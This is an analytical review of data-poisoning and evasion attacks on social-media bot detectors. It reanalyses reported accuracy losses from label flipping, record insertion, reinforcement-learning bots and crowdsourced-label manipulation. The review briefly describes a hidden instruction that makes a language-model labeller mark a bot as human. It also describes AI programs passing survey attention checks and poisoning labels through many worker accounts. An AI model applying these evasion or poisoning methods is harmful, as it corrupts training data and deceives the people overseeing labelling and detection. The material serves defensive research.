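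A defence that combined several models, first to look for manipulation and then to classify the account, reached 86% accuracy under a mixture of attacks. The researchers report 90% accuracy before the attacks and 72.5% under attack without the defence. The 90% does not match their own error rates. Before the attacks, the two working models caught an average of 80.3% of bots and wrongly flagged 12.9% of humans, which gives an accuracy of about 84% if there are equal numbers of bots and humans. From that starting point, the attacks would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points instead of 17.5, and the defence would have raised it slightly above its original level.

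These evasion attacks could also poison the training data of a platform that uses language models to label it. A hidden instruction that made the model classify a bot as human would add a false label to the next training set.

Detectors built for accounts run by language models have high reported accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which combines an account's text with its behaviour, reached 98.46% and 97.50% on two datasets. It writes each account's history as a string of letters standing for original posts, reposts and replies, then measures how far the string can be compressed, because repetitive histories compress more. It also estimates how likely each post is to be machine-written.

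On these figures, generated accounts rarely pass as human, but the datasets may make them too easy to recognise. One dataset takes its bots from a simulation, which determined their habits. The other combines bots from 2023 with human accounts collected up to six years earlier, so a classifier could separate them partly by features that changed on Twitter in the meantime. Katyal says that there is no public, manually labelled collection of confirmed language-model bots. If so, the pass rate on a live network is unknown.

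### Varied bots against two detectors

Accounts can also adapt without a language model. Jin and Liao (2025), in *Prevention Is Better than Cure*, trained simulated bots by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. The bots could post existing tweets, follow people, edit their profiles or wait a day. A detector checked them every ten steps and suspended any that scored above 0.5. The bots received the detector's scores during training, which an outsider would not normally have.

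One detector was a random forest with 145 features. The other was BotRGCN, a graph neural network that judges an account partly by the accounts it is connected to. When the bots aimed only to avoid suspension, 81.8% to 99.7% of them survived against the random forest and 48.8% to 85.9% survived against BotRGCN, depending on the strategy.

More elaborate bots sometimes did worse. Adding a program that edited easily changed profile features, such as the length of the description, raised survival against the forest from 81.8% to 94.0% but lowered it against the graph network from 85.9% to 60.0%. A defender who tests only against the most elaborate bots could therefore miss a weakness that a simpler bot would expose.

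The bots succeeded partly because the detectors were weak. In ordinary tests, the forest had an F1 score of 50.1% and the graph network 57.5%, and each wrongly flagged about a tenth of human accounts. Stricter thresholds would have caught more bots but also wrongly flagged more humans. For the forest, a threshold that caught accounts with the average score of its best-hidden bots would also have flagged 21.5% of humans.

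Jin and Liao also ran the tests with bots that tried to attract an audience. Fewer of these bots survived in eight of the ten combinations of strategy and detector. The survival rate for the simple strategy that had done best against the graph network fell from 85.9% to 18.8%. A poisoning account meant only to enter the training data as genuine does not need an audience, so it can avoid much of the behaviour that exposes accounts used for promotion.

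### Features that depend on other people or on time

Language models help much more with some kinds of mimicry than with others. The table lists what an attacker needs in order to change each type of feature.

| Feature | What a change requires | Help from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Text of posts and profile | Writing or rewriting | Large |
| Posting times and software | A site's rules or a program | Small, because this was already cheap |
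| Likes given and accounts followed | The owner's own actions | Small, for the same reason |
| Followers and list memberships | Decisions by other users, or bought or fake followers | Indirect, through more appealing posts |
| Two-way conversations | Somebody to reply | Can write only the attacker's side |
| Account age | Waiting, or buying an old account | None |

Data on real bots give some idea of how hard it is for a fake account to gain followers. In the TwiBot-22 collection, 15.4% of the ordinary users whom bots had followed followed them back, according to Jin and Liao. The figure was 3.3% for users whose posts the bots had shared and 2.8% for users they had mentioned. The invented account from the beginning has 40 followers and follows 900 people. If it followed another 1,000 at the same rate of return, it would have 194 followers and follow 1,900 people. Its ratio would improve from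 about 22 to 1 to about 10 to 1, but at that rate it could never get below 6.5 to 1 without unfollowing people. The human accounts in Katyal's data had an average ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

Good posts might attract followers with less effort. In about 63% of the cases in which an ordinary user followed a bot, there was no record of the bot approaching the user, and Jin and Liao attribute most of these cases to the bots' posts. The evidence for this is weak, however, because their model, which predicted follower growth from the content of posts, had a larger average error (0.082) than simply assuming the average growth rate (0.061).

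Faking an account's age takes time or money. An owner cannot change the creation date in the platform's records, but an attacker can open accounts long before using them or buy old ones. A bought account's history may not fit its new use. Katyal gives the example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby and six weeks of coordinated political messages. Its age and average posting rate could look normal, so a detector would have to compare its recent and earlier behaviour.

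Real conversation is still hard to obtain. Ordinary users mentioned the TwiBot-22 bots 157,125 times, but 97% of those mentions were not mutual. A language model can keep up one side of a conversation for as long as someone answers, which removes much of the labour that interaction required of Weibo's workers. One operator can also make two accounts answer each other. A feature that only counts conversation partners would not distinguish these exchanges from ordinary ones, so the detector also has to examine who the partners are.

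## Twitter, 2019: copies of accounts with the opposite label

Giving a fake account a false label takes no work, unlike making each one behave like a real user. In a 2019 master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Price tried both kinds of poisoning on the same Twitter data. The attack already mentioned, which gave copied bots more likes, mostly had no effect. The other attack added copies of accounts and gave each copy the opposite label, and Price reported that it reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. However, the false labels may also have entered the data that Price used to score the detectors, which would explain most of the 20 points.

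### Three types of bot, three algorithms

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues described how they assembled the Cresci-2017 collection that Price used. It contains 3,474 genuine accounts and 4,912 social bots from three campaigns, one retweeting a candidate for mayor of Rome, one promoting a phone app and one advertising products on Amazon. Many of these bots looked convincing on their own, so the researchers identified them by comparing whole groups of accounts. They also bought 3,351 fake followers from three online shops and gathered 2,661 cruder spambots, some of which posted job offers or scam links.

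Price used ten features to train separate detectors for social bots, fake followers and spambots, each of which had to be told apart from the same genuine accounts. For each task, Price compared a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a generalized linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The table gives their accuracy on clean data. The last column gives the accuracy of labelling every account with the more common label, assuming Price used the whole collection.

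| Task | Linear model | Nearest neighbour | Support vector machine | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bots | 93% | 98% | 96% | 59% |
| Fake followers | 98% | 95% | 95% | 51% |
| Spambots | 95% | 98% | 93% | 57% |

### A false copy beside the true record

For the first attack, Price copied a random sample of the accounts, reversed the labels on the copies and added them to the data. The sample ranged from 1% to 20% of the accounts, and Price repeated the experiment with three different draws. Price calls this label flipping, but the attack adds records and leaves the originals in place. At 20%, the data contained 20 false records for every 100 true ones, a poisoning rate of 16.7%.

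Accuracy, precision and recall all fell by as much as 20 points, and Price put the accuracy of a successfully attacked detector at 75%. The linear model was the most affected and the nearest-neighbour classifier the least. Price repeated the claim of a loss of up to 20% in a shorter version published later that year with the thesis supervisors, Sven Nõmm and Jaan Priisalu.

A loss of this size is surprising for random copies. In the earlier group of 80 accounts labelled fake and 20 labelled genuine, copying a random fifth with reversed labels would add about 16 false "genuine" records and 4 false "fake" ones, giving 84 fake and 36 genuine. If a group has *f* fake and *g* genuine labels and the attacker copies a share *r* of the records, the gap shrinks from *f* − *g* to (1 − *r*)(*f* − *g*). On average, the majority label stays the same until every record has a false copy. Most of the classifier's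 decisions should therefore stay the same, although the majority would change in some groups by chance, and a linear model could be affected more because a few mislabelled accounts with very large counts can shift its weights.

### False labels in the test data

To measure clean accuracy, Price split the accounts into a training set and a test set. For the attack, Price added the false copies to the dataset and trained the models with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine. The thesis does not mention setting aside untouched accounts to test the poisoned models. If the scores came from the cross-validation, about a sixth of the records in each test part had a false label, and a detector was marked wrong when it classified one of them correctly.

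Suppose that the attack does no harm to a detector with 93% accuracy. Out of every 120 scored records, 100 have true labels, and the detector's output matches 93 of them. The other 20 have false labels, and its output matches those only when it is wrong, which is 7% of the time, or 1.4 records. Its score is therefore 94.4 out of 120, or 79%. For an accuracy *a* and *r* false labels per true label, the apparent loss is *r*(2*a* − 1)/(1 + *r*), which is 14.3 points here. Precision and recall would also fall, from 97% to 81% and from 91% to 80%, so the drop in all three measures does not show that the detector itself got worse.

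Price does not state which detector ended at 75%. The linear model for spambots is a good candidate, because it started at 95% and would have lost exactly 20 points. False test labels alone would have lowered its score to 80%, accounting for 15 of those points. If the detector was instead the linear model for social bots, false test labels would account for 14 of the 18 points lost.

In either case, about four or five points remain that could be real damage. Khan and Abusager measured similar losses with a clean test set. With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7.1 points on handwritten digits and 5.0 on pictures of clothing. Their attack replaced the true labels, so it should have been stronger than Price's, although the larger number of classes probably weakened it.

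The ranking of the algorithms also suggests that the linear model suffered some real damage. False test labels lower an accurate detector's score more than a less accurate one's. For social bots, they would have taken 16 points from the nearest-neighbour classifier and only 14 from the linear model. Price found that the linear model lost more, so something else must have reduced its score. False test labels may explain almost all of the nearest-neighbour classifier's loss. They alone would have brought its accuracy on social bots down to 82%, and it apparently never fell below 80%, because Price's charts of it run from 80% to 100%.

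If Price did test the poisoned models on untouched accounts without mentioning it, the full 20 points are real, and bot detectors are much more fragile than the later image experiments suggest. Scoring the same models on the original accounts alone would settle this. A defender can use the same comparison to detect poisoning. If a detector's cross-validation score drops sharply while its score on a trusted set of accounts barely changes, many of the newer labels are probably wrong.

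### Bots with more likes

In the second attack, Price copied up to 30% of the accounts, kept their labels correct and added likes to the bots among the copies. The increase rose in 50 steps, from 1–50 likes to 2,450–2,500. Price left the copied genuine accounts unchanged because reducing their likes could have produced negative numbers.

Of the nine detectors, only the linear model for spambots, which had been 95% accurate on clean data, showed a significant loss. A linear model has only one weight for likes, so bots with thousands of likes can weaken that weight for all accounts. A nearest-neighbour classifier can instead treat the altered bots as a separate cluster. Price did not test this explanation.

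Price averaged the results of ten random draws of accounts and picked out three settings with unusually low accuracy. Price then used two more draws to check whether the low accuracy would recur at those settings.

| Accounts copied | Likes added to each copied bot | Average of first ten models | Eleventh model | Twelfth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1,700–1,750 | 82% | 82.6% | 83% |
| 19% | 250–300 | 77% | 88% | 87% |
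| 3% | 150–200 | 79.5% | 93% | 94% |

Only the first result held up in the new draws. The third, which would have been the most worrying because it needed so few records, almost disappeared. The attack covered about 1,500 combinations of settings, so some of the lowest scores were probably low by chance. Price concluded instead that the model must be sensitive to a particular set of accounts, and suggested that changing fewer than a hundred records might lower accuracy by as much as 50%. This is still a guess, because Price lacked the computing power to look for such accounts. Alternatively, the model's fit may have been unstable at some settings, whichever accounts the attack changed.

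Even the 22% in the first result overstates the number of altered records, because the copies of genuine accounts were exact duplicates. If Price drew the copies evenly from all the accounts in the task, about 585 were altered bots, or 8% of the enlarged dataset. If those bots were also among the test records and the model missed every one, its score would have fallen by about 7 points, to 88%. The other 5 points would then be errors on unaltered accounts. The attack therefore seems to have damaged one detector, though by less than the headline figure.

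### Paid labellers as a way in

False labels did more harm than extra likes in Price's experiments and took less computation, so Price considered how an attacker could plant them. Many researchers pay people on crowdsourcing sites, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Figure Eight, to label accounts. According to Price, an attacker who compromised this labelling could reduce a detector's accuracy to 75%, but would first need to know what data a team was collecting, when, and who was labelling it.

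Price did not simulate this route, and the copying attack is a poor model of it because a dishonest worker mislabels an existing account instead of adding a copy with the opposite label. If the researchers accept the false label, it replaces the true one and so counts twice as much as a false copy, but researchers rarely rely on a single worker.

Cresci and colleagues tested whether people could correctly classify 4,428 accounts whose true labels the researchers already knew. They ran the test on CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, with typical safeguards. At least three workers classified each account, and the majority answer became its label. No worker could classify more than 100 accounts, and the researchers used only workers who got more than 70% of hidden test questions right. In total, 247 workers gave 13,284 answers.

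Majority voting makes a small group of attackers much less effective. Suppose that honest workers are always right, attackers always lie, and the site assigns three workers to each account at random. If attackers give a share *p* of the answers, they falsify a share 3*p*² − 2*p*³ of the labels. With 10% of the answers they would falsify 2.8% of the labels, and with 20% they would falsify 10.4%. To falsify a fifth, they would need about 29% of the answers. Because each worker could label at most 100 accounts, that would have taken at least 39 worker accounts in this campaign.

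Honest workers also make mistakes, which help the attacker. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, used three annotators per post. It cites a theoretical result that the error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as the number of workers grows, but adds that the annotators must be reasonably reliable. The workers in the Twitter campaign met this condition for genuine accounts and traditional spambots, where their majority vote was correct 92% and 91% of the time. For social bots, it was correct only 24% of the time. If the workers' errors were independent, each worker was right about 32% of the time on social bots, and asking nine workers instead of three would have reduced the majority's accuracy to about 12%.

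A detector trained on these votes would have had worse labels than in Price's attack, even without an attacker. Among the social bots and genuine accounts, 1,175 of the 2,770 labels (42%) would have been wrong, and 1,065 of those errors would have marked a bot as genuine. The test questions did not reveal the problem because the researchers had chosen easily recognisable accounts for them. An attacker's false votes on the social bots would have been hard to tell apart from the honest mistakes.

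### Checking the workers

Sites also let researchers restrict a task to workers with a good record, but this does not always keep out careless workers. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post. All had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, but several of the most prolific still labelled posts without reading them. The researchers attribute the high approval rates partly to employers who accept bad work for fear of poor reviews from workers. A qualification test excluded too many people. Only 11 of the 47 who took it scored 80% or more, and workers completed 20 of 1,600 tasks.

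Comparing the workers with one another was more useful. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven on fewer than a quarter of posts, and had others label those posts again. In the two affected batches, average agreement with the majority label rose from 75% to 87% and from 71% to 91%. This method works well for catching people who answer at random, but someone who lied on one post in five would stay well above the threshold. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) had already described such an attack, in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones while increasing the error on chosen items.

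Such an attacker does not need to reduce average accuracy. In a second experiment, Khan and Abusager added a small white square to 5% of their training images and gave them all the same label. The trained classifiers then assigned 97% to 100% of other images with the square to that class, while their accuracy on normal images fell by at most 0.7 points. If the same method worked on accounts, the attacker would need to control both the labels and some distinctive trait of the accounts.

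Language models have made simple checks on workers less reliable. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study that paid people to label social-media posts, included three attention checks in every 30 posts, each telling participants which label to choose. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed two. They also banned the use of AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who copied text. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a survey-answering program that passed 99.8% of such quality checks in 6,000 trials.

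Estimates of how often paid participants use such tools vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI help in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants, but in more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found much lower rates, about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of some 4,800 from 12 other companies. The estimates differ partly because Xu and Malkin included people who used AI to help write an answer, while the other study looked for responses that a program had probably completed. Prolific funded that study and supplied its detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test.

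People who use AI to save time are not poisoning the data on purpose. The problem also affects AI companies. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors paid to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. But the same tools let one person run many worker accounts, with AI reading the instructions and passing the checks. Redundant labelling then gives less protection, because three answers to the same question may all come from one person.

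The exact method Price proposed is no longer fully available. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported in August that Amazon would permanently end the service the following month. Researchers who move to other sites will still need test questions that include difficult accounts, with answers they have established some other way. Cresci and colleagues recommend having annotators compare the activity of many accounts side by side. They found the social bots this way, whereas paid workers, who judged one account at a time, mostly mistook them for real people.

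## Twitter, 2020: relabelled records compared with invented ones

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Fake Twitter Account Detection*, Kantartopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues (2020) compared relabelling existing records with inserting new ones, using the same Twitter data and classifier. Price, who tested false copies, did not compare them with relabelling the original records. According to the 2020 paper's figures, relabelling 7% of the records cut accuracy from 81% to 48%, and inserting new records equal to 5% of the data cut it to 38%. Both losses are far larger than those from random injection on Weibo, where up to a quarter of the training records had false labels. But the Twitter data came entirely from accounts linked to a Russian propaganda organisation, with no known genuine users among them, and some of the reported figures contradict one another.

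### Fifty one-question trees

The classifier was AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one. Here each weak classifier was a decision tree with a single test, such as whether an account has more than 1,000 followers. The algorithm builds the first tree with all training records weighted equally. It then gives more weight to the records that tree misclassified, builds a second tree on the reweighted data, and continues until it has 50 trees. The trees vote on each new record, and the votes of more accurate trees count for more.

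This procedure can give false labels extra influence. Suppose the first tree gets 19% of the records wrong, and an attacker then relabels another 7% that still look fake. The tree now disagrees with 26% of the labels. In standard AdaBoost, the records that one tree misclassifies make up half of the total weight for the next tree, so the relabelled 7% would have about 13% of the weight in the second round. The researchers chose AdaBoost partly because they considered it generally resistant to noise.

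Each record was one tweet with some details of the account that posted it. The paper lists seven features: region, language, the number of accounts followed, the number of followers, the number of "updates" (tweets, retweets and likes) by the account, whether the tweet was a retweet, and the account type. The classifier did not use the text. The researchers trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, without tuning its settings.

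### The two procedures

Kantartopoulos and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the data and the classifier. In the relabelling attack, the attacker picked records of fake accounts at random and labelled them clean. They started with 1% of the records, measured the classifier's accuracy, and relabelled more until accuracy fell below 60%. The share rose by three percentage points at a time at first, and by one point later. If the researchers followed this rule, they tried 1%, 4% and 7%, so accuracy was still above 60% when 4% of the records had false labels.

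The attacker used this knowledge only to decide when to stop. Random relabelling needs no access to the model, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out, but choosing the most damaging records requires it. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), the attacker has the same full knowledge and uses it to find the labels whose reversal would most reduce a tree's accuracy. An attacker who chose records this way should do at least as much damage as the random attack of 2020.

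In the insertion attack, the attacker copied existing rows, edited the copies, and added them to the dataset before training. The attacker gave each copy the name of another author in the data, the region "Unknown", a legitimate account type, and an update count taken from a random row. Each copy was also marked as an original tweet rather than a retweet.

Most of these changes did little to disguise the rows. The classifier did not use the author's name, and the account type supplied the label. Among the other features, only the region, the update count and the retweet mark changed. The language and the numbers of followers and accounts followed still came from the copied tweet. The inserted rows were therefore close to Price's false copies, and the attacker did not model them on real users. Kantartopoulos and colleagues left testing fake records modelled on real users to future work, along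 with the reverse case of legitimate users who have features typical of fakes. Their review of earlier research describes crafted records that resemble a legitimate user with a decent number of followers, so a reader could easily assume that they had tested such records.

Both attacks also require write access to the labels, which a person who can only open accounts does not have.

### Reported errors that do not add up

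After the insertion attack, the classifier missed 50% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2% of the legitimate records, according to the paper. Before the attack, it had missed none. The researchers concluded that adding crafted records damages a classifier more than relabelling existing ones when all the data are available at once.

However, these error rates are inconsistent with an accuracy of 38%. A classifier that misses half the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of everything else is right at least 50% of the time, whatever the mix of records. If the two percentages are shares of all records, the accuracy is 48%, which is the score the paper reports for relabelling.

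The results on clean data are also inconsistent. The classifier correctly identified more than 200,000 fake records and wrongly flagged about 40,000 legitimate ones. If those 40,000 were its only errors and its accuracy was 81%, there were about 210,000 records in total, but these two groups alone contain more than that. The figures come close to fitting only if the classifier recognised almost no legitimate records. In that case, a program that labelled every record fake would have been about as accurate, so the 81% may not show that the classifier had learned anything.

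### A dataset without genuine users

The data came from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff ran accounts that often posed as Americans. Twitter gave the US Congress lists of accounts it had linked to the agency. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) collected the accounts' tweets and sorted the accounts into types. FiveThirtyEight's *Why We’re Sharing 3 Million Russian Troll Tweets* announced the public release, which has 2,973,371 tweets from 2,848 accounts in eight categories.

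| Category | Tweets | Share of the release | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English | 837,725 | 28.2% | Mostly Russian |
| Right Troll | 719,087 | 24.2% | Posed as supporters of Donald Trump |
| News Feed | 599,294 | 20.2% | Posed as local news services |
| Left Troll | 427,811 | 14.4% | Often posed as Black Lives Matter activists |
| Hashtag Gamer | 241,827 | 8.1% | Word games, some of them political |
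| Commercial | 122,582 | 4.1% | Mostly diet and exercise products |
| Unknown | 13,905 | 0.5% | Too few tweets to classify |
| Fearmonger | 11,140 | 0.4% | An invented food-poisoning scare |

None of the categories means "genuine user". Deeply Trivial's *Statistics Sunday* (2018) counted the categories in the raw files and found the same eight. Linvill and Warren assigned the categories by hand, and when they independently coded the same 50 accounts, their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the accounts played distinct roles, but every role belonged to the same operation.

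Twitter's lists had included some real people by mistake. Linvill and Warren helped journalists find four people on the first list who had no connection to the agency, and a later list left them out. In their own analysis, Linvill and Warren set aside 18 accounts that seemed to behave like ordinary people. According to the notes published with the data, FiveThirtyEight's *3 million Russian troll tweets*, the researchers removed 19 accounts that they thought very unlikely to belong to the agency. A few real users may remain in the release, and no column identifies them, but the researchers had removed the most likely candidates before Kantartopoulos and colleagues used it.

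### What "legitimate" may have meant

Kantartopoulos and colleagues describe the account type as either malicious or benign. In the release, however, that column contains the themes that Linvill and Warren assigned. Kantartopoulos and colleagues do not explain how they turned these themes into two classes.

The researchers may have counted the News Feed accounts as legitimate. Accounts such as @TodayPittsburgh linked to real regional news and posted at a steady rate. News Feed tweets make up 20.2% of the release, so a program that labelled every tweet fake would be 79.8% accurate, close to the reported 81%. But the paper gives a false positive figure of 13%, close to the combined share of the Hashtag Gamer, Commercial and Unknown categories, 12.7%. These two matches suggest different answers, and either could be a coincidence.

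The researchers may also have made the labels themselves. They say that fake accounts are difficult to identify by hand and that statistics on the data helped them build a better algorithm. They also suggest that people who comment on another country's election may need investigating. If they labelled accounts by rules of this kind, the classifier was learning to reproduce those rules.

In any of these cases, the same organisation ran almost all the accounts in both classes. Each "false positive" in the paper was probably one troll's tweet assigned to the wrong group of trolls. The 2% false-positive rate after insertion therefore cannot be used to estimate how many genuine users a platform would wrongly suspend, and the 50% of "fakes" missed may be half of the agency's political accounts or half of some other group.

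### Whether the features gave away the answer

The account type appears in the list of features and also supplies the label. If the classifier had received the exact label as a feature, a single tree would have been enough for 100% accuracy on clean data. These attacks would also have had almost no effect, because changing an account's type and label together keeps the two matched, and the classifier would still learn to rely on that match. The reported accuracy of 81% suggests that the classifier did not receive the exact label. The list may simply include the column that the classifier was supposed to predict.

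A partial leak is still possible. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn against giving a detector features that helped to select or label its training accounts, because the detector then does well on known data but poorly on new accounts. They accuse Hays and colleagues, among others, of using such features, including Twitter's verified badge, to make the published detectors look worse than they are. Language may be such a feature in the Russian data, because Linvill and Warren used it to define the Non-English category. If the 2020 study placed that whole category in one class, the language column would have identified the class of more than a quarter of the tweets.

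Splitting the data into training and test sets could also have leaked information. An average account in the release posted about 1,000 tweets, and *Data Story*, a student analysis of the data, found that 119 accounts wrote roughly half of the tweets. A random split would put tweets from most of these accounts on both sides. An account's follower count changes little from one tweet to the next, so the classifier could partly learn to recognise accounts it had already seen. Keeping all of an account's tweets on the same side would prevent this. The tweets would have to be grouped by account name, because a processing error had rounded many of the ID numbers in the public files, according to BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Swarmed The Charlottesville March* (2018).

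These leaks would make the classifier look better on clean data than it would be on new accounts. They do not explain why its accuracy fell so far after the attacks.

### Too much damage for so few records

As in Price's experiments, false labels may have entered the test data of the 2020 study. The paper describes adding invented rows to the whole dataset and, in its outline of the relabelling attack, measuring accuracy on the training data. It never mentions a test set that the attacker did not touch.

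False test labels could explain only a small part of the losses, however. If the attacks did no harm to a classifier that is 81% accurate, reversing 7% of the test labels would lower its score by at most 7 points, to 74%, but the reported score was 48%. With five false rows added for every 100 original ones, it would still be right on at least 81 of 105, or 77%, compared with a reported score of 38%.

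So few false records would also normally do limited damage. Suppose an attacker relabels seven of 100 training records. The old decision rule then disagrees with at most seven more labels. If training picks the rule with the fewest errors, the new rule must fit the altered labels at least as well as the old one does. At most seven of the new rule's real errors can match false labels and so go uncounted, which means it makes at most 14 more real errors than the old rule. If the attacker instead inserts five records, the old rule makes at most five more errors on the enlarged data. The original 100 records keep their true labels, so the new rule makes at most five more real errors on them.

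On this reasoning, relabelling should have caused a loss of at most 14 points and insertion at most 5, but the reported losses were 33 and 43. These limits apply even if the attacker chooses the worst possible records, as long as the test data resemble the training data. AdaBoost can exceed them because it minimises errors only indirectly, through a penalty that grows quickly for records it gets badly wrong.

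Even allowing for this, the results are strange. If about 81% of the records were fake, a program that called everything fake would agree with 74% of the training labels after the relabelling attack. A classifier that is right about only 48% of the true labels can agree with at most 55% of the altered ones, so AdaBoost would have fitted its own training data much worse than that program. The gap is larger for insertion, where the program would agree with 77% of the training labels and AdaBoost with at most 41%.

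One explanation is that the training and test data contained different mixtures of accounts. Suppose a group of similar tweets has 51 fake and 49 legitimate examples in the training data, but 90 fake and 10 legitimate ones in the test data. Relabelling two of the fakes reverses the majority in training, and accuracy on this group then falls from 90% to 10%. The paper does not say whether the researchers split the data at random. A second experiment divided the dataset into 12 periods, and the classifier's accuracy on clean data ranged from 37% to 98% across them, so the mixture certainly varied within the dataset. A scoring mistake would also explain the results, and the published figures do not show which explanation is correct.

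### What remains of the comparison

The conclusion that insertion is more harmful than relabelling has little support. The researchers used different amounts of poison for the two attacks and reported one accuracy figure for each, without repeating the attacks on new random draws. In the 12-period experiment, relabelling did more damage. A simple count also suggests that relabelling should have the larger effect, since seven relabelled records shift the balance between the labels by 14 votes and five inserted records shift it by five. Insertion may have had one advantage, because its rows all had an unknown region and were marked as original tweets. The classifier could have learned to treat that combination as a sign of legitimacy. The researchers did not test this, for example by inserting the same number of unedited copies.

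The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Labelling fake accounts as genuine should make a classifier miss more of them, as happened on Weibo when the researchers put paid accounts into the normal class. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* also describes work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's accuracy. These results don't support a general rule that 5% or 7% of false records is enough to halve a detector's accuracy.

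The percentages are also a poor measure of how much an attacker would have to do. Seven per cent of the release is about 208,000 tweets, roughly as many as its five most prolific accounts posted. The 2020 attack relabelled single tweets at random, which would leave many accounts with some tweets marked fake and others marked legitimate. A defender could find these contradictions by grouping the tweets by author. On a platform that labels whole accounts, an attacker might need to change only five labels to affect the same number of tweets, and all of an account's tweets would then have the same label. The effect on the classifier could be quite different, because the false labels would fall on a few types of account instead of spreading across all of them.

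A better test would need genuine users, and researchers had already shown how to include them. *Still Out There* (2019) trained a classifier to separate Russian trolls from other Twitter accounts, with a precision of 78.5% and an AUC of 98.9%. When applied to accounts that had mentioned prominent journalists in late 2018, the classifier flagged 3.7% of those accounts as likely trolls. *Data Story*, a student project, also needed a baseline from outside the Russian data, and added 1.8 million tweets by the general public.

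No later study appears to have compared relabelling with insertion on data that include real users, using the same number of false records for each. The closest is *Adversarial Botometer*, by Najari, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), which used 39,264 tweets by people and 5,172 by social bots from the Cresci-2017 collection. Their detector classified tweets by their text instead of by account details. They poisoned its training data with examples chosen from the collection or written by a text-generating program. They trained this program first on tweets by bots and then on tweets by people, and used the detector's verdicts to make its writing more human. This is closer to the imitation of real users that Kantartopoulos and colleagues had left for later. But the 2020 attacks labelled fakes as legitimate, whereas Najari and colleagues added their examples to the bot class. Their experiment therefore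 tested whether a detector can still tell people from bots when some of its bot examples read like human writing, and it included no relabelling attack.

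## How accepted accounts become training data at the next retraining

In the Twitter experiments of 2019 and 2020, the researchers added the false records to the training data themselves. Someone who can only open accounts has to get the platform to add false records. Regular retraining makes this possible because the platform needs recent examples of genuine users and cannot review them all by hand.

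### From accepted account to "genuine" example

Suppose the owner of the invented account has deleted its links and made its other features look ordinary. The account can then enter the training data in four steps:

1. The current classifier gives it a low score, and the platform leaves it active.
2. The platform stores its features along with those of other accounts.
3. Engineers preparing the next training set need examples of genuine users. They may use the old classifier's verdict as the label, or count an account as genuine because nobody has complained about it.
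4. The new classifier learns that accounts with these features are genuine.

Some fakes enter the training data this way even when nobody plans to poison it. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, the classifier caught 450 of 500 fakes and wrongly flagged 475 of 9,500 genuine users. If its decisions were used as training labels, 50 of the 9,075 accounts labelled genuine would be fake, or 0.6%. Of the 925 accounts labelled fake, 475 would be genuine, or 51%. When fakes are rare, the classifier's past decisions are therefore fairly safe as labels for genuine accounts but very poor as labels for fake ones.

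An accepted account does not necessarily change the classifier's decisions. If the old classifier supplied the label, it already treated accounts with those features as genuine, so one more "genuine" label does not change the majority label among similar accounts. The stored labels may do harm later, when reviewers try to correct the classifier. Suppose 1,000 fakes of a new type have been stored as genuine, and reviewers then discover the type and correctly label 300 new examples. The next classifier is trained on 1,000 "genuine" labels and only 300 "fake" labels for that type, so it continues to accept it. The engineers also have to find the stored accounts and correct their labels.

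Decisions can change more directly when an account's label and features date from different times. An account might look ordinary when the platform labels it and start posting spam a month later. If engineers combine the old label with the new features, they add an obvious spam account to the genuine class. Hijacked accounts can have the same effect without mimicry, because their "genuine" label was once correct. *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags* (Imam, 2021) found that health-related spam campaigns in Arabic hashtags used hijacked accounts to fool detectors. One such account dated from 2016 and had more than 49,000 tweets. A defender can reduce this risk by rechecking labels whenever the features change.

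### Where the usual description comes from

Kantartopoulos and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, describe an attack that uses look-alike records whose tweets avoid sensitive words and hashtags. The attacker can mark these records as available for future retraining. Kantartopoulos and colleagues attribute this attack and a relabelling attack to *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018), but that paper contains neither attack.

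Yu and colleagues studied evasion. In their model, a defender sets a detection threshold for each member of a network. An attacker who knows the thresholds then slightly alters a malicious message and chooses the member from whom it will spread. The researchers tested this with 4,601 emails on artificial networks of 64 members. The attacker creates no user accounts and does not tamper with the training data. The study includes retraining only as a defence for comparison. The defender repeatedly adds the altered messages to the training data with their correct "malicious" label, which is the opposite of poisoning. This defence often worked less well than adjusting the threshold of a single member.

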